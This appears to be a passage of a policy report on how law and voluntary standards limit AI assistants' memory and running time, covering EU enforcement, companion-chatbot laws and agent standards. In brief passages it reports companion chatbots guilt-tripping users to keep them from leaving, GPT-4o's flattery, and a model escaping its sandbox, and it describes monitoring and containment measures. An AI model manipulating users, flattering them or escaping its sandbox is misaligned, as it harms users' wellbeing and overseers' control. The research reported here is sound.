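European regulators have rarely tested how these rules apply to chatbots, and a court overturned their best-known penalty. That case began with a fault on 20 March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April, after OpenAI agreed to make changes.

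The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first GDPR fine for generative AI. The Garante said OpenAI had not reported the fault to the regulator, had not identified a legal basis for training its models before it began, had given users too little information, had not checked their ages, and had not run an information campaign that the Garante ordered in 2023. It also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

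In March 2025, the Tribunale di Roma suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the court annulled the decision because the wrong regulator had made it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

The GDPR gives a company with a main office in the EU one lead regulator, in that office's country. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. Italy's regulator, the Garante, opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, the Irish regulator told OpenAI that it recognised the company's Irish subsidiary as its European base.

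The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that coordinates national regulators. Under that opinion, if a company sets up its main European office during an investigation, the case moves to the new lead regulator unless the first one has already made a final decision. The Garante did not decide until November 2024, nearly nine months too late.

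The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that the practical result for the Garante is still much like losing on the merits. PPC Land (2026) sees the case as evidence of a structural weakness in European enforcement, because a company can change its regulator partway through an investigation. The rule has a sensible purpose, to spare companies conflicting decisions from some 30 authorities, but it makes enforcement depend heavily on Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European offices.

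Italy's Garante has fined both OpenAI and Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, which was fined €5 million in 2025. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) leaves out the Luka fine when it describes the record in its title as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". Neither fine was for keeping memories too long, so even if the OpenAI fine had been upheld, it would have done little to establish when a chatbot must delete what a user has told it about an illness.

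Judging by fines alone, a company could reasonably expect a small penalty for ignoring the rules on memory. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual revenue. For OpenAI, that would be hundreds of millions of dollars, many times the fine Italy imposed, but a fine anywhere near that size looks unlikely.

OpenAI nevertheless changed its default in Europe, so fines may not be the threat that matters most. Regulators' orders can make a company change a product before any penalty is settled. The 2023 ban shut OpenAI out of the Italian market for about four weeks, far sooner than any fine could have taken effect. In January 2025 the Garante used the same power against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In 2024 the Irish regulator went to court, and X quickly agreed to stop using certain posts by European users to train its chatbot, Grok.

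### What regulators recommend for agents

Guidance on agents is more specific about memory than the fines were. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published the most detailed guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, in February 2026. Pliauškaitė, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the AEPD the first European authority to issue such elaborate advice. The UK regulator had published a shorter commentary in January.

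The AEPD recommends strict retention periods that differ by type of data. It suggests that agents automatically expire outdated or unused memory entries, which would limit how long memories are kept as well as chats. It also suggests that organisations let users switch persistent memory off, or leave it off by default where a task does not need it. The AEPD notes in a footnote that telling an agent to disregard a stored fact is not the same as switching storage off.

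Another recommendation is to divide an agent's memory by task, case and user. Suppose a company's AI travel agent learns that an employee needs an aisle seat because of an illness. If all the company's agents share one memory store, an agent that helps managers plan promotions might retrieve that fact. With separate stores, the travel agent can keep booking aisle seats without exposing the illness to anyone else.

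The AEPD also warns about activity logs, which it treats as a kind of shadow memory. A company might erase a mention of someone's illness from the agent's notes while the language model's provider still has the prompt that contained it. The AEPD therefore advises keeping prompt content out of the model's own logs and recording only what each task needs. Without any logs, though, it is hard to find out why an agent made a mistake.

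These recommendations show that regulators can describe workable limits on memory, but they are not yet requirements. The AEPD presents most of them as measures an organisation could adopt, depending on the risk, and its guidance excludes agents that people use in their private lives. A Dot that manages someone's personal email falls outside the guidance, although the company that runs the Dot still has duties under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance on generative AI, revised in October 2025, addresses only the EU's own institutions (EDPS, 2025).

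In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen parts of EU data protection law. It would narrow the definition of personal data and confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. It would also give them some leeway when sensitive data remain in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to the narrower definition in February 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the package before it can take effect.

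The proposal would keep the principle of storage limitation and the right to erasure. The change to the legal basis would probably matter most for the woman with depression, because a company could more easily defend its use of her chats. However, the leeway for leftover sensitive data may not cover a note that an assistant wrote on purpose.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

In the United States, by contrast, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of using its articles without permission. The Times and other publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's logs for answers that reproduced their work, and argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete those chats.

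On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until the court said otherwise. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. It covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers who used OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or developers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI does not store their prompts or answers.

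Before the order, a chat deleted on 1 June would have been gone from OpenAI's systems by about 1 July, but the order required OpenAI to keep it indefinitely. The order also covered temporary chats, which people had chosen because OpenAI promised to delete them within 30 days.

OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises, required engineering work, and rested on speculation, since the publishers had not shown that OpenAI was destroying evidence. It stored the preserved chats separately and let only a small legal and security team access them. Sam Altman argued that conversations with an AI should be protected like those with a lawyer or doctor. One ChatGPT user tried to join the case, warning that the order amounted to mass surveillance, but Wang rejected both the request and that description. In June, the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order.

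OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI went back to deleting chats within 30 days. It still had to keep the data it had already preserved and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified.

After a further demand from the publishers, Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. These came from chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way, so a shorter retention period would have left fewer to hand over.

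The case also shows that a court order can override a promise to delete chats after 30 days, because the company still holds each chat during that time. Zero data retention withstood the order because there were no chats to preserve. The customers who remained protected were mainly organisations with contracts, while individuals on the most expensive personal plan lost their protection.

OpenAI's notice to users in June 2025 listed no exception for Europeans. OpenAI did not say whether the order violated the GDPR, only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the demand. The GDPR lets a company refuse erasure when it needs the data for legal claims, so OpenAI could argue that it was complying with both the order and the GDPR. But that exception applies much more clearly to a few relevant records than to the deleted chats of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case.

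### Rules on data, but not on running time

European law regulates what an agent stores much more than how long it runs. An agent could run for ten years and comply with the GDPR if it had a valid purpose throughout and kept no more data than it needed.

The law can still give a company a reason to end a task. If someone asks a Dot to watch their internet bills and then changes provider, the original purpose is gone, and reading emails from the old provider would be hard to justify. But the GDPR doesn't require the company to check after 90 days whether the purpose still exists. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. That rule depends on the kind of decision, so it applies equally to an agent that runs for a minute and one that never stops.

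The AEPD comes closest to setting a limit on agent runs. Its list of possible controls includes "circuit breakers and hard step limits", which can halt an agent that gets stuck in a loop. It also suggests making users and agents prove their identity again during long sessions. Both are recommendations, and neither requires a person to decide whether the agent should continue.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not limit how long an agent can run either. Its strictest rules cover high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and the Commission has proposed postponing them. These rules require a way for a person to interrupt the system, such as a stop button, but do not require anyone to use it. Personal agents like Dots mostly fall outside the high-risk category. The more relevant rule for them is that people must be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI. In Europe, that rule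 should protect someone like the buyer whom Muse misled.

The Act can even lengthen retention, because companies must keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. If the woman's job application went through such a system, its logs might hold traces of her case after the employer had no other use for them. Companies will have to reconcile this minimum with the GDPR's principle of storage limitation. The EDPB and the Commission planned to publish joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together (EDPB, 2026).

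Some ChatGPT features already have small limits on how long they run, which none of these laws requires. OpenAI says scheduled tasks may pause if nobody attends to them for a while. If a voice conversation running in the background on a phone seems to have gone quiet, ChatGPT asks whether the user is still there and ends the session if nobody answers. OpenAI may have added these checks mainly to save computation, but they show that asking a person to renew a session is technically easy.

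## Companion chatbots: attached users and laws on continuous use

European data protection law restricts what an assistant stores, but not how long a person uses it. California, New York and China now regulate length of use, mainly for companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. Some people become so attached to a chatbot that they fight to keep it, as happened when OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model.

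### The model that OpenAI removed twice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users missed the older model's warm, flattering manner. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only subscribers got the model back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

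On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, its second attempt to retire the model. It said subscribers had needed time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It added that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. Users protested again, partly because they found the new model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

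By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, or 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The percentage understates loyalty to the model because free users could not choose it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

A company can therefore end a system that people are attached to, but OpenAI needed six more months and a replacement that imitated what users liked about GPT-4o. It also gave low use as its reason, not GPT-4o's role in delusional chats. A limit on persistence would probably meet more resistance, because it would take something away without offering an equivalent.

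People seem to have missed the way GPT-4o talked more than its memory of them, since ChatGPT keeps its notes about a user when the model changes. The tools for moving memories between assistants cannot transfer a model's way of talking.

### What makes people attached

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran one of the largest trials of how chatbot use affects people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

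In one study, people who spent more time each day talking to a chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to chat, so lonely people may have chatted more. This makes the study weaker evidence for time limits, which assume that fewer hours would mean less harm.

Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence than open-ended ones. Some laws exempt work assistants on the grounds that people do not become attached to them, and this finding casts doubt on that reasoning.

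Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tested the chatbot's design more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Across trials with 3,532 people, they adjusted a model internally to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over a month of use, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but showed growing signs of attachment. The researchers detected no benefit to people's psychological or social health. Because they assigned the versions at random, the study is better evidence that a company's design choices cause attachment.

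Some companion apps also make it hard to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In about four cases in ten, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people kept talking out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

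Fang and colleagues did not vary whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, so their trial could not measure how memory affects attachment. New York's legislators nevertheless made memory part of their definition of an AI companion.

### What the laws require

California's SB 243 became law in October 2025. Another California law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, followed in September 2026 and replaces SB 243's rules for minors with stricter ones.

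| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 | China, interim measures | California, Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 1 July 2027 for the main duties |
| Who gets the time rule | Users of all ages | Users the company knows are under 18 | Users of all ages | Users under 18 |
| Threshold | The start of a chat, then every three hours | Every three hours | Every two hours of continuous use | One hour per session and two hours per day |
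| What happens | A notice that the user is not talking to a human | A reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | A reminder to watch the time | The chat stops, unless a parent has changed the limit |
| Stored conversations | No rule | No rule | Users must be able to copy and delete them | Memory off by default, with looser terms from age 16 |
| Penalties | Up to $15,000 a day | At least $1,000 per violation for an injured person who sues | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000); regulators can stop the service | Lawsuits by public prosecutors and by children who suffer harm |

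The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, defines a companion as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT has many other uses, so it probably falls under the law. Legislators dropped two provisions from an early version of the bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that version would have given the three-hour notice to adults too and restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines hard to leave.

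New York's law covers software that remembers earlier chats and simulates emotional rapport, according to AI CERTS's *New York Chatbot Safety Regulations Challenge AI Companion Firms*. Companies might therefore have an incentive to remove memory from their chatbots to avoid the law. The governor's announcement, carried by Flack Broadcasting, presents the law's required notice as a way to "interrupt extended use". But under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the notice only has to state that the user is not communicating with a human. It doesn't have to suggest a break, and the user can continue the chat.

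Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that only the attorney general can enforce New York's law. The maximum penalty is about $5.5 million a year, which OpenAI would take in within two hours at its expected 2026 revenue. The penalty is probably still enough to make companies comply, because showing a notice costs almost nothing.

China published draft rules on 27 December 2025 and final rules on 10 April 2026. They apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, and they require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this reminder as a duty toward users who show signs of dependence, but City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), applies it to all continuous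 users. Providers must also show users who show signs of dependence pop-ups reminding them that an AI wrote the messages.

The Chinese rules also address manipulative goodbyes. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. The fines are small for a large company, but regulators can suspend new registrations or close a service, and app stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

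### A reminder and a stop

Of the four laws, only Adam's Law itself limits how long a chat can last. Suppose a 15-year-old starts talking to a companion at 7 p.m. and doesn't pause. In New York she would see a notice at 7 and another at 10, and SB 243 would give her a break reminder at 10. In China the reminder would come at 9, unless the service's mode for minors set a shorter limit. She could dismiss all of these notices and reminders. Under Adam's Law, the chat would end at 8. She could chat for one more hour later that evening, but then not again with that company until the next day.

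The daily limit counts only time spent on chatbots that one company controls, so she could switch to a rival's. This weakens her protection, but it gives companies little reason to break the law, since the rival's chatbot also has to stop after two hours.

The law's text, published by CalMatters (2026), also restricts what the chatbot may remember. It defines "persistent conversational memory" as using earlier conversations in later ones, and requires companies to turn this off by default for children. If the 15-year-old mentions a fight with a friend on Monday, the chatbot cannot bring it up on Tuesday unless a parent has turned memory on. A 17-year-old can reopen Monday's chat and continue it, provided the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. The company can also turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has effective safeguards, such as preventing memory from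 reinforcing conversations on risky topics.

The definition excludes information needed to "enable user preferences". A broad reading of that phrase could exempt much of what ChatGPT's saved notes contain, since many of them record preferences.

Switching memory off does not mean deleting the chats. If a company learns that a child is at serious risk of self-harm, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and leave the child's account open.

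California may also have a gap in protection. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's reminder for minors, with no delayed start date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the reminder would end six months before the new limits begin.

### Whether reminders change behaviour

OpenAI began suggesting breaks during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, but it does not appear to have published how often people take them. The best evidence comes from other products and is discouraging.

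TikTok set a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, but they could pass it by entering a code, so in practice it was a reminder. It cut average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal figures from a lawsuit by Kentucky that NPR reported in 2024. Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths (2014) studied a message that an online casino showed after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. About nine times as many players stopped at that point once the casino introduced the message, but they were still fewer than 1% of those who reached it.

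Legal limits on use can also fail. In 2019, China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell. They could not separate children from adults in the data, so they could have missed a fall among children. Children could also have played on an adult's account, and they could get around Adam's Law the same way.

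Companies have changed their products beyond adding reminders. Character.AI, which runs one of the largest companion services, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then lowered the limit until the ban took effect in late November. No law required the ban, and rivals still admitted teenagers. But families had sued the company over the deaths of children, and minors were a small share of its users. The case fits the expectation that liability can make a company keep a limit its rivals lack.

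OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 that let parents switch off memory and set hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT. By January 2026, it was also using a system in most markets to predict whether a user is under 18. Adam's Law will make similar options the default. No one is known to have been fined so far for ignoring a time threshold under the New York, California or Chinese rules.

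### Why legislators could agree

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT about it. The state Senate passed it with no votes against. The public can understand a death preceded by recorded chats much more easily than a distorted user profile, and few politicians want to defend a child's right to use a chatbot for hours at a time.

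In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if certain harms were foreseeable. Newsom feared that the bill could amount to a ban, according to DLA Piper (2025). Technology groups had lobbied aggressively on both AB 1064 and SB 243, the narrower bill that Newsom signed, according to *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

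OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. But in January 2026, the company joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in backing a ballot measure, and it later supported Adam's Law. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory". A late amendment narrowed the circumstances in which families can sue. Gizmodo reported that it was unclear whether Sam Altman had any part in the amendment.

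This is roughly what the competitive argument predicts. OpenAI already had parental controls and age prediction, so a statewide rule required less new work from it than from a company with neither. The rule also meant that no large rival could gain teenage users by ignoring the limits. A startup lobby objected that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on small companies, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

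### Why the support may not extend to work agents

Legislators have deliberately exempted workplace tools from laws on companion chatbots. Adam's Law exempts chatbots that an employer provides only to its staff. New York exempts tools for employee productivity, according to Nelson Mullins. The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025) had no such exemption in its definition of covered services, but the final rules exclude work assistants that do not involve continuing emotional interaction.

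A work agent has adult users and a paying customer who wants it to keep running, and a limit of two hours a day would make most agents useless. When a work agent goes wrong, the usual result is a deleted inbox or a stranger at the door. Legislators are unlikely to unite over harms like these.

The companion laws use the wrong measure for agents. Adam's Law counts the time a child spends chatting, so if a teenager asked an agent to watch for concert tickets and closed the app, the agent could run all night without using any of the two-hour limit. The law would restrict the agent's memory more than its running time, because it limits the use of earlier conversations whatever the chatbot is doing.

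A California proposal for companion chatbots would suit agents better than a fixed time limit. Under the proposal, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, a chatbot would warn a user after a first credible sign of crisis. After a second sign within 72 hours, it would stop responding until a person had reviewed the messages. A similar rule could pause an agent after two attempts to exceed its permissions. Businesses would have less reason to oppose this rule because it would interrupt only the runs that had gone wrong.

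### Adult choice and the loss of a companion

The main objection to limits for adults is that adults are entitled to decide how to spend their evenings. An isolated person may have no better company, and someone who talks to a companion for three hours usually knows that it is software and learns nothing from New York's notice. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a comparison from Fudan University, Xin (2026) argues that American law leaves such relationships to individual choice and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while China treats users as vulnerable and regulates more broadly. Adam's Law, which came later, moves California closer to the Chinese approach, but only for minors.

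The experiments complicate the argument that people use chatbots for long periods because they choose to. If a chatbot keeps people talking by making them curious or angry, the extra time is weak evidence of what they want. A rule against manipulative goodbyes would address this without limiting anyone who wants to stay, and it would respect adults' choices better than a cap on hours.

Limits for children can affect adults too. A company that does not determine users' ages has to apply the children's protections to everyone. It can lift the time and memory defaults only for users it knows are adults, so adults who want to avoid those defaults have to let the company learn something about their age.

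Another objection is that losing a companion can itself cause harm. In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from its Replika companions. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that many users felt the update had replaced their companion with a different one, and that they mourned the original. In related surveys, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. Luka restored the feature for existing users in March 2023 under user pressure, which later also reversed the first removal of GPT-4o.

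This is a stronger argument against abrupt endings than against limits in general. A child who loses access at 8 o'clock can return the next day, whereas Replika's users did not know whether the companion they remembered would come back. China requires companies to give notice, where possible, before they close a service. Character.AI reduced teenagers' access gradually, which gave them a few weeks to adjust, though that may have been little comfort to those who relied on it most.

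## Voluntary commitments and technical standards for agents

The laws on companion chatbots mostly exempt work agents, and European data protection law sets no maximum running time, so for now a general limit on always-on agents would have to come from companies or standards bodies. Both published rules or advice for agents in 2026, but the best-known texts set no fixed limit on how long an agent may run or remember, and no date by which a person must renew its authority.

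### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day OpenAI introduced Dots, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company monitors its most advanced models during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor also checks it, and a board committee receives the reports. An agent could read its owner's email for three years without a new instruction and still satisfy all four layers, as long as the company monitored it and it stayed within its permissions.

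Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the accord, which has no penalties and originally had no timeline, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Trump called it morally binding. In December the companies agreed that by the end of that month each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

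A run limit would fit naturally in the January standards, and the auditor could then check whether the company kept it. But the standards are internal, and a company that sells an always-on agent has little reason to volunteer such a limit. The quality of the audits is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in who audits the auditors. The concern is reasonable because each company hires its own auditor, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who can do them.

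An earlier set of White House pledges shows how well companies may keep voluntary commitments. In 2023, fifteen companies promised measures such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored those companies and Apple, which joined later, on what they had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was about 50%. On protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that had secured its weights without saying so would also score zero, so the study may understate compliance. But rivals have the same incomplete information when they decide whether to keep their own promises.

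### Credentials that expire

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on AI agents on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Part of NIST's work on agents concerns identity and authorisation, meaning how a computer system identifies an agent and determines what that agent may do.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the same month, asks whether an agent's identity should last for only one task or stay fixed, but does not answer. It limits the project to agents that organisations use internally, leaving personal agents such as Muse for possible later work. NIST has since summarised the public's comments and is still accepting more.

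NIST has been clearer about credentials, the keys and tokens that give an agent access to other systems. *Back to the Future*, an August blog post by two NIST specialists, warns that developers often give agents long-lived keys because this is the quickest way to get them working. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it. The post recommends that short-lived agents have equally short-lived credentials.

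*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity and checking it again at every critical operation. The coalition is an industry group whose founders include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. SpruceID, which sells identity software, told NIST that an agent's identity should persist, but its permissions should cover only one task and a limited time.

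These proposals resemble run limits, but a credential can expire without stopping the agent. One example is the Dot that keeps watching an internet bill after its owner has forgotten about it. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, the email provider gives the agent's software an access token that lasts, say, one hour. The provider can also issue a refresh token, which the software exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires, so the agent keeps its access without the owner doing anything. Expiry still helps with security, because someone who steals an access token can use it for at most an hour.

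The email provider could turn this into a run limit by making the refresh token expire after 90 days and requiring the owner to sign in again. Owners might then approve renewals without thinking. NIST's specialists call this consent fatigue and compare it to attacks in which criminals send login requests until the victim accepts one. Renewing access every 90 days would cause much less fatigue than approving every action. An owner with ten such tasks would get about 40 requests a year, or fewer if the agent listed them all on one screen.

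### Rules for testing and deploying agents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks. They include using computing infrastructure only once where possible, restricting the ways an agent could keep itself running, and being able to terminate it quickly. After an incident, the company should check its containment before letting the agent resume. These practices suit failures like the one OpenAI described in July, in which a model escaped its sandbox, but they are less useful when an owner forgets about an agent that is still doing exactly what it was asked to do.

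In January 2026, Singapore's government published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is also voluntary. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before deploying it, and to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. An agent that only reads and summarises might never reach a checkpoint, so nobody would have to decide whether it should keep running.

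The leading AI companies also have their own safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists long-range autonomy as a subject for research, but this concerns what a model can do, not how long a customer may leave it running.

The frameworks also show that companies may loosen commitments their rivals have not made. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that such unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. If companies are willing to loosen commitments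 on catastrophic risks, they are unlikely to treat a limit on memory as more binding.

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2024) makes the clearest proposal for agent expiry in *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*. He suggests a standard way for agents to wind down after a certain number of actions, amount of time or degree of impact, with closer scrutiny for agents built to last indefinitely. Internet data packets already have a similar limit, a counter called "time to live". Each router lowers the counter by one and discards the packet when the counter reaches zero, so a misdirected packet cannot circulate forever. The rule works well partly because senders gain little by breaking it, whereas an agent's owner may gain a lot from letting the agent continue.

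| Text | Closest term to a persistence limit | What an agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Monitoring and audits | Run and remember indefinitely while monitored |
| Booth and colleagues' draft for NIST | A question about whether identity should last for one task | Run and remember indefinitely, since the draft sets no rule |
| Coalition for Secure AI | A short-lived identity | Continue under a new identity issued automatically |
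| NIST, NSA and CISA | Single-use infrastructure where possible, and a means of stopping agents | Keep running if nobody detects a problem |
| Singapore's framework | Human approval at checkpoints | Run indefinitely between checkpoints |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Safeguards for dangerous capabilities | Run indefinitely if the model lacks those capabilities |

### What developers disclose about their agents

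Companies can hold each other to a norm only if they know how each other's agents work. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 prominent agents, using public sources and correspondence with their developers. Developers had disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no testing by third parties for 23. The researchers judged 13 agents to have the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of these.

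The researchers also found no documented way to stop some agents that act autonomously, including products from IBM and HubSpot. These agents may have undocumented stop buttons, but customers cannot rely on them when choosing a product. The main findings concern safety testing and oversight, and do not include how many developers disclose how long an agent keeps its memories.

The index covers products available at the end of 2025, before Muse, Dots and Duet were released. OpenAI and Anthropic have described the approval rules for their new agents in some detail, so disclosure may have improved for the best-known products. A repeat of the survey could also ask whether an agent ever expires and what happens to its memory when it does.

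### Why Do Not Track failed

A voluntary limit is most likely to hold if rivals can see who has adopted it, outsiders can detect breaches, buyers or insurers require it, and every serious competitor takes part. The browser setting Do Not Track met few of these conditions.

From 2011, people could set their browser to send a signal asking websites not to track them. In February 2012, at a White House event, the main US advertising groups promised to honour the signal by the end of the year. That May, Microsoft announced that its next version of Internet Explorer would send it by default. Advertisers objected that a default did not express a user's choice, and Yahoo said it would ignore the signal from that browser. The largest advertising coalition left the talks on a common standard in 2013, and Yahoo stopped honouring the signal altogether in 2014. The standards group closed in 2019, and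 Firefox, one of the first browsers to offer the setting, removed it in 2025.

Websites received the signal, but users could not easily tell whether companies obeyed it. Advertisers, who paid the websites, wanted the tracking, so a company that complied lost revenue to those that did not. The agreement also depended on few people using the setting, and it broke down when Microsoft threatened to make its use common. A renewal rule that companies accept while it is optional could fail in the same way.

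Persistence limits have two advantages over Do Not Track. Do Not Track sent requests to hundreds of advertising companies that most users had never heard of, whereas a few companies provide most of the popular assistants and have accounts with their users. A person can also see whether an agent has stopped, because it no longer sends messages or completes tasks. But persistence limits are harder to keep in one respect, because users lose something useful when an agent stops or forgets, unlike with Do Not Track or Apple's tracking prompt.

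Global Privacy Control, a signal similar to Do Not Track, has done better because California requires businesses to treat it as a request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims that it had ignored such signals and committed other violations. Do Not Track mainly lacked a penalty for businesses that ignored it, and better technology would not have supplied one.

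### Whether rivals could detect a breach

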